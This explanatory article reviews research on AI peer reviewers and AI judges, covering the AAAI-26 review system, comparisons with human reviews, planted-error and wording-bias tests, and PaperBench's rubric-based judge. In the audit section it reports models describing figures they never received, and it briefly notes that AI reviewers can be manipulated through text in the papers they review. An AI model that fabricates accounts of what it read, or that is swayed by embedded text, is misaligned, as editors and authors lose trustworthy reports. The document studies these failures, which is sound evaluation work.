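For its 2026 meeting AAAI added an AI review, clearly labelled, to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, built the system and describe how it worked:

1. **Conversion.** A text-recognition model called olmOCR turned each PDF into plain text, with the equations and tables in a format that a language model can read. In early trials the reviewing model had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so the later steps used both versions.
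2. **Five examinations.** GPT-5 went through the paper five times, each time with new instructions and the results of the earlier passes. The "story" pass asked whether the evidence supported the paper's main claim and whether the gap it claimed to fill was real. "Presentation" covered clarity. "Evaluations" covered the choice of data, comparisons and statistics. In "correctness" the model checked equations, proofs and algorithms, and in "significance" it compared the paper with related work.
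3. **Tools.** During the evaluations and correctness passes, GPT-5 could run Python code to test a calculation. During the significance pass, it could search the web, with instructions to cite only published work.
4. **Draft and self-critique.** GPT-5 combined its findings into a draft with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references. It then reread the draft against the paper, looked for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and wrote a final version.
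5. **Screening.** A second model, o4-mini, looked for remarks that were offensive, biased or revealed who the authors were, and for missing parts. People read every review that it flagged.

The screening model did not see the papers, so it could catch an insult but not a false claim about a proof. The accuracy of the criticisms therefore depended on GPT-5 checking its own work. The team tested the references separately, using a detection tool that flagged ten of the 1,356 references in a random sample of 100 reviews. The team checked those ten by hand and found that all the works existed, though one was cited with the wrong venue.

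The whole run took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, and OpenAI covered the cost with donated credits. The AI reviews contained no scores or accept/reject recommendations. Every paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase, so the AI reviews did not replace human reviewers. The senior committee members who decided which papers went on to the second phase could read all of these reviews.

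### What the AAAI-26 survey measured

Biswas and colleagues then invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, both AI and human, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents marked how far they agreed with statements about a review, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviews came out ahead on six of the nine criteria that applied to both kinds of review. These are the five largest leads and the three deficits, with positive numbers favouring the AI reviews:

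| Criterion | AI compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Made technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | −0.38 |

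Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Committee members answered further questions, and 46.6% of them agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching, while 49.4% agreed that it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

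Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. The AI reviews may have mostly repeated what the committee already thought, or members may have read them and been unconvinced. Respondents also received the survey before the final discussion of papers in the second phase. Every paper got an AI review, so AAAI, unlike ICLR, had no comparison group for estimating the effect on decisions.

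The two kinds of review had different raters, which complicates the table:

| | Responses from authors | Responses from committee members | Authors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviews | 575 | 1,434 | 29% |
| Human reviews | 2,500 | 1,325 | 65% |

Biswas and colleagues pooled the ratings from authors and committee members to get the overall figures. If authors, who have more reason to resent criticism, rated every review half a point lower than committee members did, the human reviews would trail by about 0.18 points (0.5 × (0.65 − 0.29)) even if the two kinds were equally good. That is too small to explain the AI reviews' lead of 0.67 for finding errors. But if authors are also readier to agree that a review made mistakes, the pooled figures would understate how far the AI reviews lag on the last three criteria. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately, and found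 that the AI reviews had a bigger advantage among authors than among committee members.

Authors also had a reason to treat the two kinds of review differently. A human review came with a score that could get the paper rejected, while the AI review only gave advice. Authors whose papers failed in the first phase received the survey together with the rejection. Biswas and colleagues checked part of this and found that authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected.

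Answering was voluntary, and the 2,009 responses about AI reviews cover at most 9% of those reviews. People with strong feelings for or against AI reviewing were probably more likely to respond. Respondents could also see which review came from the AI system. Some objected to AI reviewing on principle and may have rated it lower, while others may have rated it higher because they had expected little. Of those who answered, 55.6% said that the review went beyond what they had expected from AI. The survey cannot separate these effects. A trial that hid the label would have removed at least the bias from knowing which review was the AI's.

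Some of the "human" reviews may have been partly AI-written. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a finding that a detector classified about 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, whose reviewer community overlaps with AAAI's, as fully AI-generated. If AAAI's reviewers behaved similarly, the survey partly compared a carefully built AI system's reviews with ones people got by pasting a paper into a chatbot, and it is weaker evidence of what an attentive human reviewer can do.

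Length probably explains some of the lead in thoroughness. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, and its reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human ones. They used another model to split the reviews into separate concerns, and found a median of 36 per GPT-5 review and 11 per human review. GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that a paper's human reviewers had raised between them, while a single human review covered 27% of those raised by the others. When they limited every review to the same number of concerns, GPT-5 was about level with the human reviewers. Its advantage came from making more points, which still helps an author if the points are sound. But more points also take up more of the author's time, and AAAI's respondents complained about long reviews full of minor issues.

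Authors can judge some of what the survey asked well. They know whether a suggestion helped, and they can usually tell when a reviewer has misread their method. They are much less able to tell whether a review missed a serious flaw, because they would probably have fixed any flaw they knew about. A review that makes ten sensible points about the presentation but misses a fatal error in the data could therefore get excellent ratings. Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on papers with planted errors, which avoids this problem.

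### Paid reviewers against Claude Opus 4.8

An AI review doesn't need to be very good to compare well with those written by thousands of hurried volunteers at a conference. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a Harvard study, compared AI reviews with much stronger human ones. These came from rapidPeer, a service run by the researchers' institute that gives academics comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. rapidPeer pays reviewers well, removes the authors' names and asks for comprehensive, constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

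King and Worthington collected 134 human reviews, dating from 2019 to 2026, of 124 papers. Judging by the service's clientele, the papers were probably mostly from the social sciences. They think people wrote all the reviews, because many are older than ChatGPT and neither style nor quality changed over time. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice. In the "matched" condition, it had only the paper and the instructions that human reviewers receive. In the "tuned" condition, it had a purpose-written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

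The main judge was GPT-5.5. King and Worthington chose a model from a different company so that it would not be rating reviews written by a related model. GPT-5.5 first read each paper and listed the topics a review should cover, so that a paper without figures, for example, would not be judged on its figures. It then compared the human and AI reviews overall and on those topics. According to Times Higher Education, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 100% of the pairs, and the AI reviews had higher average ratings in all seven areas, including methods, theory and use of sources.

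A language model that rates another model's reviews above human ones on every criterion may simply favor AI prose. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and comparing again. They report that the AI reviews still won on every criterion they measured, so a preference for AI phrasing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a rewrite cannot add content, so if the AI reviews made more points or covered the paper more evenly, a judge that rewards coverage would still rate them higher.

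They also checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, since a judge comparing two reviews might prefer one that states a falsehood confidently. The AI reviews contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. This is probably the study's most valuable result, because it measures the reviews' accuracy rather than readers' preferences. But an AI review with three times as many claims as a human review would contain about as many false ones. This may partly explain why AAAI's respondents thought the AI reviews more prone to technical errors, since they rated whole reviews and the AI ones were long. Another possible reason is that GPT-5 is an older model than Opus 4.8. A claim can also be correct without being important enough to belong in a review.

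Three former editors of leading journals read ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their verdicts, which is 26 out of 30 if each editor judged all ten pairs. Because the editors all read the same reviews, these verdicts carry less information than 30 verdicts on 30 different pairs would. Suppose most of the editors favoured the AI review in nine of the ten pairs. If editors in general had no preference, the AI review would do that well only about 1% of the time, so ten pairs are enough to show that editors like these usually prefer it. But the 95% confidence interval for how often they prefer it would run from 55% to nearly 100%. The papers ranged from formal mathematical modelling to purely qualitative work, and ten pairs are too few to show whether the preference holds in each field.

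In *The Machine Starts*, the political scientist Musgrave objects that the judges did not have the papers and so could compare only the form of the reviews. This is a fair criticism of the overall ranking, which GPT-5.5 made from the reviews alone. Someone who hasn't read a paper can tell whether a criticism is specific and clearly argued, but not whether it is right, and the separate check of claims only partly makes up for this. Musgrave also complains that King and Worthington did not test whether the judges preferred form or substance, but he overlooks the rewritten reviews. Finally, he objects to the rubric, arguing that the judges rewarded completeness, whereas a good journal referee picks out the few points that matter most.

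rapidPeer's instructions did ask reviewers to be comprehensive, and told them not to focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. The human reviewers were therefore doing the job they had been asked to do, but it was the job of helping an author revise. An editor deciding whether to publish needs something else, and the study doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is better at that.

King and Worthington say they did not measure whether the reviews led to better revisions, or what would happen to research as a whole if many journals switched to AI reviewers. Researchers could test the first by randomly assigning authors an AI or a human review and having experts compare the revised papers. The second is harder to test. AI models tend towards conventional ideas, and if a few of them reviewed most papers, authors everywhere would get similar advice. King asked Times Higher Education,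 "should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?" He had expected the study to justify human reviewing and now plans to change what rapidPeer does, so he had little to gain from this result. No journal has yet peer reviewed the paper.

King and Worthington summarise two comparisons at medical journals that disagree. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* and found that the human reports raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT's. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors at a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were AI-written. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because the first comparison examined what the reviews contained and the second measured what editors thought of them.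 The models and journals also differed, and one comparison of each kind is not enough to tell which difference mattered.

### When experts and an AI judge disagree

GPT-5.5 and the three editors agreed on which kind of review was better, but the experts and the AI judge in *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came to opposite conclusions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues studied literature reviews, which survey the published research on a topic instead of criticising a single paper. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers, matched them to topics they knew, and showed them two anonymous drafts side by side. The experts chose the better draft, called a tie or rejected both on each of five criteria: coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for further research, and overall usefulness as a starting point.

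Across about 3,000 such judgements, human drafts came first on all five. AI drafts won 208 (23.0%) of the 904 matches against human drafts that produced a clear winner on overall usefulness. The experts thought the AI drafts often read like efficient bibliographies, with little explanation of how the lines of research were related.

Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the same matches to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with a minimal prompt. They turned both sets of verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 200 points usually means winning about three matches in four. The ratings for overall usefulness were:

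| Source of the draft | Experts | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The AI judge ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten, more than 2,000 points behind GPT-5.2. Its disagreement with the experts was almost entirely about these drafts. It ranked the nine AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, with only two swaps between neighbours and a rank correlation of 0.97. A developer could use a judge like this to find out which of two AI systems writes better literature reviews, but it could be badly wrong about whether either system writes better than a person.

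A second AI judge would not have exposed the problem. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on overall usefulness about 75% of the time, while Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts only about 61% of the time (counting cases where the experts had no clear favourite as half an agreement). On support for claims, structure and research suggestions, the two models agreed more often than the experts did among themselves. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to shared preferences, such as for fluent and well-formatted text. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so their preference for human drafts was not just noise.

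GPT-5.5 may not have made the same mistake with the rapidPeer reviews. It is a newer model, the texts were of a different kind, and the editors' verdicts favored the same side as its own. But King and Worthington needed it to compare human writing with AI writing, which is the comparison Qwen3-235B failed at, and the human evidence that GPT-5.5 did better comes from ten pairs.

Zhao and colleagues brought the judge's ratings much closer to the experts' by putting examples in its prompt. For each match, they supplied earlier matches with a similar topic or structure, along with sample research suggestions. The correlation with the experts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on overall usefulness and from 0.43 to 0.84 on research suggestions. The sample suggestions all came from human drafts, so some of the gain on research suggestions may have come from the judge learning to favour suggestions that resemble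 what people write, without getting better at recognising good ideas.

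## Planted errors and changes of wording

Testers can find out what an AI reviewer misses by altering a paper. A good reviewer should object to a planted error, but its score should stay the same if testers change only the wording or the authors' names.

### How to build and score the tests

Suppose a paper presents a new method for recognising crop disease from photographs of leaves. Existing software mislabels 12% of the photographs and the new method mislabels 9%, and both the abstract and the results table give these figures. A tester plants an error by changing the 9% in the abstract to 6% and leaving the table alone. The paper now contradicts itself, which anyone can see by comparing the abstract with the table.

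The tester shows a judge both versions of 100 papers and asks whether each version contains a contradiction. Suppose judge A answers yes for 70 of the altered papers and 60 of the unaltered ones, while judge B answers yes for 50 of the altered papers and 5 of the unaltered ones. A catches more of the planted contradictions, but it answers yes almost as often when none was planted. Balanced accuracy accounts for this by averaging the share of unaltered papers and the share of altered papers that a judge gets right. A's is ½ × (0.40 + 0.70), or 55%, and B's is ½ × (0.95 + 0.50), or 72.5%.

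Most AI reviewers write a full review instead of answering yes or no, so a person or another model has to check whether any criticism identifies the planted error. A review with forty criticisms has more chances to hit the error than one with five. To count false alarms, someone would have to judge which criticisms of the unaltered paper are unfounded, which is slow because published papers contain genuine errors too. Most tests with planted errors report only the hits.

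For the wording test, the tester writes two versions of the leaf paper with the same numbers, one in which the method "reduces errors" and one in which it "appears to reduce errors". The judge scores each version separately. Suppose that over 100 papers the two versions score equally 60 times, the confident version scores higher 30 times and the hedged version scores higher 10 times. A judge that was inconsistent but unbiased would favour each version about equally often, and would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 only about 0.2% of the time. To test for bias towards famous universities, the tester swaps the authors' affiliations instead.

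### Planted errors at AAAI-26 and in *Beyond Imitation*

The first tests of this kind were small. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes one in which Liu and Shah put a single error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of the errors.

Biswas and colleagues built a much larger planted-error test for the AAAI-26 review system. They took accepted papers from the 2025 conference and had a language model edit the source files to introduce five kinds of weakness, one for each of the system's five passes. Another model then judged whether a review explicitly identified the planted weakness. For comparison, they generated reviews from a single prompt.

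| Kind of weakness | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The single prompt found most of the errors in equations, proofs and algorithms. The extra passes helped most with errors in the story, where a paper's evidence doesn't support its main claim. Both methods did worst on significance, which fits the complaint in the AAAI survey about poor judgement of novelty and importance. The significance pass on its own found 53% of the planted weaknesses in that category, so the system found some weaknesses that it then left out of the final review.

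These figures count only hits, so if the full system's reviews also contain more criticisms, some of its lead may come from volume.

A wrong detail matters less than a false main claim, so Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, graded their planted errors by severity. Most of the team works at Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each of 257 conference papers into a graph that links its claims, evidence and methods. Each item's distance is the number of links between it and the nearest main claim, so a main claim has distance 0. In the leaf paper, the overall error rate would be at distance 0 and the model of camera several links away. They planted one contradiction at each distance, each in a separate copy of the paper, for a total of 1,164 altered copies.

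Their own review system runs on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. It reads a paper three times, first to outline it, then to take detailed critical notes, and finally to write the review. The team generated four reviews of each altered copy and counted the contradiction as found if any of the four identified it. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. The other systems tested included the reviewer from the 2024 version of The AI Scientist.

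The rivals ran on OpenAI models, so Teo and colleagues also ran the simplest one on Claude Sonnet 4 and gave it the whole paper instead of a truncated text. With these changes, it found many more contradictions, but still far fewer than the three-pass system. The model and the longer text therefore explain part of the lead, and the three-pass system's way of reading explains another part.

All the systems found fewer of the contradictions that were farther from a main claim. Teo and colleagues take this as support for their measure of severity. But authors repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a change to a main claim probably contradicts more of the text and is easier to notice.

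OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had found the contradiction. When Teo and colleagues gave o3 unaltered papers, where the right answer was always no, it was correct 99.9% of the time. So o3 rarely gives credit for finding an error that isn't there, but the reviews could still have contained many unfounded criticisms. Because o3 recognised only 86.8% of the contradictions that the system correctly found, the true detection rates are probably somewhat higher than the reported ones.

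The closest thing to a count of false alarms comes from a small user study in which authors ran their own manuscripts through the system. Over 38 sessions, they rated 82 of the weaknesses it listed and agreed with 56 (68%). Some of the other 26 may have been valid criticisms that they did not want to hear.

### The audit of two lenient models

A planted error is a fair test only if a reader could find it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, checked whether a reader could find each of 145 errors planted in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026, and kept the passages or figures that contradicted the altered text. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, wrote 9,900 reviews of the altered manuscripts and 165 unaltered ones under various conditions.

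The models found 12.1% of the errors with ordinary instructions and 22.2% with an added sentence telling them to cross-check figures, tables and claims. Alharbi recommends such an instruction as the default in trials of AI-assisted review. However, the models received the instruction only with the altered manuscripts, so the audit can't show whether it also increased false alarms on sound ones.

Detection varied widely by type of error. From text alone, Pixtral found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, and 36% of the contradictory numbers. Qwen found 28% and 1%. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising.

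The models' scores were as poor as their error detection. Human reviewers had given the clear rejects an average of 3.4 and the clear accepts 6.8, but from text alone both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised the scores, by as much as 0.9 points for Qwen, yet the models then found fewer errors. In half of the reviews written from text alone, the model described figures it had never received, despite instructions to write "not assessable" in such cases. An editor could easily mistake these descriptions for evidence of careful reading.

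Alharbi also swapped the authors' affiliations. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with no names, 7.44 with prestigious institutions and 7.38 with invented obscure ones. Pixtral's scores also hardly changed, and error detection didn't change significantly. This is weak evidence that AI reviewers in general ignore prestige, because models that give nearly every paper a 7 have little room to show favouritism, and other researchers have found bias based on authors' affiliation and seniority. Both models are also well behind current ones, and Biswas and colleagues' results suggest that a better system would catch far more of the errors.

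### Errors that authors made themselves

A judge can find a planted contradiction by comparing passages, because the correct statement is still somewhere else in the paper, but many real errors can't be found this way. Suppose the researchers in the leaf study had photographed each plant several times and put some of its pictures in the training data and others in the test data. The method would look more accurate than it is, but the abstract, tables and conclusion would all agree. A judge would have to understand how such an experiment can go wrong to find this error.

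Planted errors can also read oddly. When Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of the contradictions they had planted, the raters found that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

The same system did much worse on real errors. Teo and colleagues ran it on papers withdrawn with a comment explaining the mistake. It found 16% of these mistakes when its criticism had to match the comment closely, and 26% when raising a similar problem was enough. The unnatural wording of planted errors is only one possible cause of the drop from 70%. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. The system also read at most ten pages of the main text, so it may never have seen some of the errors. The papers' authors had missed these errors at least once, so the errors were probably harder to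 find than average.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. Each paper's authors had acknowledged the errors, 32 of which led to retractions. Models had to list every error they could find in a paper. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported, about one in 16, were on the list. Son and colleagues counted every unlisted error as false. The 6.1% would be too low if some of those errors were real, but their case studies led them to think that this was very unlikely.

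Those results are from 2025, and models have improved since. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer systems on SPOT's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, 29 errors in 26 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single attempt. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computing on the difficult ones, found 89.7% (26 of 29).

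The rise from 21.1% to 55.2% overstates the progress, because Jayaram and colleagues used a more lenient grader and left out duplicated images, a category in which o3 had found nothing. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors when Son and colleagues gave it four attempts. SPOT's papers date from 2024 or later, but a 2026 model may have been trained on their retraction notices. The Google tool might also have found the notices if it searched the web during the test. Teo and colleagues turned off web search for withdrawn papers for this reason.

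Even so, 26 out of 29 is a strong result, and it shows that detection rates can be high for errors that weren't planted. Jayaram and colleagues argue that a single model call on each submission to the preprint server arXiv would have caught more than half of the errors in these retracted papers beforehand, but they don't report how many false alarms it would have raised. When they offered an earlier version of the tool to authors at two conferences, 55.8% of respondents at one and 64.8% at the other considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Many of the criticisms were also useful, since 35.4% of respondents at the second conference said that the tool had found a significant gap in their theory.

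A high score on planted errors is poor evidence that a judge will catch mistakes that experts miss. A low score is more informative, because a judge that overlooks a plain contradiction between an abstract and a table is unlikely to find a subtle flaw in a proof. Planted errors are also a fair way to compare two systems, provided someone counts both systems' false alarms.

### Judges of research agents

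AI judges also grade research agents, which search for sources, reason over many steps and write a report. The judge may see the whole record of the agent's work, not just the finished text. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), from Yale and IBM Research, tests these judges with 472 planted failures, such as a faulty inference, a misread search result or an unsupported claim in the report. Two trained annotators checked each failure.

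The judge scored the original and the damaged version separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. None of the 14 models reached 55% in any of the three areas:

| Judge | Reasoning | Use of tools | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

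Ties count as failures, which may explain why these figures are worse than guessing. A judge that gives both versions the same score gets 0%. One damaged step in a long record may not change a score on a coarse scale, even if the judge noticed it. But the percentages don't separate ties from cases in which the judge preferred the damaged version, which would be a much worse failure. Either way, a developer who uses such scores to choose between two similar runs of an agent would often get no useful answer. Judges did better when they examined individual steps or passages.

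### Confident and hedged versions of the same paper

In October 2026, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues) ran the wording test on 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper four times, with confident phrasing, with hedged phrasing, with vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native English writers, and with those typical of non-native writers. Each version had to be grammatical and keep the scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version and scored it from 1 to 10.

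Whether a paper was in native or non-native English did not significantly affect any model's overall scores. To check that the test could detect such a bias, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the models to give weight to style. Four of the six then significantly favoured the native version, but Qwen3 VL and GLM-4.7 did not, so the original result is less convincing for those two. The non-native versions were also in polished, publishable English, so real papers with grammatical mistakes might fare worse.

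Confidence made a clear difference for all six models. The last two columns give the share of papers for which a model scored only one version above 4.5, the assumed cutoff for acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
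| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The acceptance figures depend heavily on the threshold. Claude's averages were 4.6 for the confident versions and 4.2 for the hedged ones, on either side of the 4.5 threshold, so a small shift changed many decisions. Gemma had nearly as strong a preference, but it scored almost every paper well over 4.5 and would have accepted both versions. Gemini's decisions changed often in both directions, partly because its scores vary a lot between reviews of the same text.

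Macharla Vasu and colleagues' data better support the claim that AI reviewers penalise heavy hedging than the paper's broader conclusion that they reward confident rhetoric. All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Claude and Gemini scored the confident versions significantly below. The hedged versions were much further from normal academic prose, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores given by all three models tested, while removing words such as "clearly" had a significant effect only on Claude's scores.

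Hedging may also be more than a matter of style. In an example Macharla Vasu and colleagues give from their own paper, "preserving" the research content becomes "seeking to preserve" it, which is a weaker claim. A reviewer who relied on the paper's claims might reasonably score the hedged version lower. But the experiments and results are the same in both versions, so a reviewer who checked them would have little reason to change the score much.

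People can also manipulate AI reviewers through the text under review. Teo and colleagues confirmed this, and Ananya (2026) reported it in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

### Closer to the human average, and still biased

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted more strongly to hedging than most of the other models, yet its scores for the original papers agreed well with human ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues held out one human reviewer of each paper and averaged the scores of the others. They then measured how close the held-out reviewer and the model each came to that average:

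alignment = 1 − |reviewer's score − average score of the other human reviewers|

with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Claude's alignment was 0.882 and the held-out reviewers' was 0.835. On a ten-point scale, Claude was typically a little over one point away from the average and a human reviewer about one and a half. GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini (0.791) were further away than the humans.

A biased judge can still do better than a typical human on this measure. Suppose three people give a paper 3, 5 and 7. Holding out each in turn, the distances from the average of the other two are 3, 0 and 3, or 2 points on average. A model that gives the paper a 5 is on average 0.67 points from those same averages. If the authors had hedged more and the model had given the paper a 4, it would be 1 point away, still twice as close as the typical human. The model's average distance would rise by only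 0.33 points, even though the hedging had lowered the paper's score by a full point.

The comparison also favours any judge that stays near the middle of the scale. In Cortes and Lawrence's model of NeurIPS scores, the quality that all reviewers see has a variance of 1.28, and a reviewer's leniency and private opinion together have a variance of 1.51. The difference between one reviewer's score and the average of three others has a variance of 1.51 + 1.51/3, or about 2.0. If a judge gave every paper the conference's average score without reading it, the variance would be 1.28 + 1.51/3, or about 1.8, so that judge would beat the held-out human. ICLR's scores may behave differently, and Claude does better than such a judge, since it ranks a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 71% of the time. But its lead over human reviewers on alignment is not evidence that it understands papers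 better than they do.

Human reviewers may penalise hedging too. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave the reworded papers only to models, so their study can't show whether people or models are more biased. They do cite preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when it is in less native-sounding English. Averaging several scores partly cancels out differences of opinion between human reviewers, but it doesn't remove a bias that a model applies to every hedged paper, however many reviews the conference collects from that model.

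## Grading against a rubric: PaperBench and its judge

When an AI judge gives a paper one overall score, nobody can tell how much of the score reflects the experiments and how much reflects confident wording. A rubric reduces this problem. It is a written list of criteria that the judge grades separately, and a formula then combines the grades.

OpenAI built very detailed rubrics for *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test it released in April 2025 in which AI agents try to reproduce 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference. An agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it never sees the rubric and may not look at the authors' code. It has to write its own code, along with a script that runs all the experiments. The testers then run the script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

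### From pass-or-fail leaves to a score

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors checked and corrected it. This took many tens of hours per paper. The rubric is a tree. At the top is a general requirement, such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced". Its branches divide into narrower requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. These final requirements are the leaves, and the 20 papers have 8,316 of them, of three types:

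- **Code Development** (3,674 leaves): the code contains a correct implementation of something in the paper.
- **Execution** (4,076 leaves): running the script carried out a particular step.
- **Result Match** (566 leaves): the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

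branch score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weights reflect how important each part is, not how difficult. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate than the standard method does. Its rubric has two branches, one for the methods (weight 2) and one for the experiment (weight 3), each with two leaves:

| Branch | Leaf | Weight in branch | Grade | Share of total score |
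|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | The code implements the new method | 3 | 1 | 30% |
| Methods | The code implements the standard method | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Experiment | The script trained a classifier with the new method | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| Experiment | The new method was more accurate | 3 | 0 | 45% |

The methods branch scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75 and the experiment branch scores (1 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 4 = 0.25. The agent's total is (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.45, or 45%, even though it did not reproduce the paper's finding.

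Real scores were also mostly partial credit for code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, averaged 21.0%, with 35.4% on code leaves, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results. People who had machine learning PhDs or were studying for one also tried some of the papers. Their best attempts averaged 41.4% on three papers after 48 hours of work, with 72.4% on code but only 8.9% on results. Partial credit lets researchers compare agents when almost none of them reproduces a result, but readers can easily take a score of 41% to mean that 41% of the findings were reproduced.

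### What the judge reads

Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an AI judge called SimpleJudge. It runs on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, and grades each leaf separately:

1. **Choosing files.** For a code leaf, the judge gets the source code, the documentation and the script. For an execution leaf, it also gets the log of the run. For a result leaf, it gets the log and the files that the run created or changed, but not the source code.
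2. **Shortening.** If the files are too long for the model to read at once, it first ranks them by relevance and keeps the top ten.
3. **Grading.** The model receives the paper, the authors' clarifications, the criterion and some neighbouring criteria from the tree. It describes what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that description, and decides whether the attempt passes.
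4. **Recording.** GPT-4o extracts the 1 or 0 and a short explanation from the answer.

The judge doesn't run any code itself. It reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant, so it could fail a correct attempt if it ranks the necessary file too low.

### How JudgeEval tested the judge

Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers, to test the judge. They wrote some of the replications from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. They graded every leaf by hand and treated those grades as correct.

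| Judge model | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.48 | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.78 | $72 |
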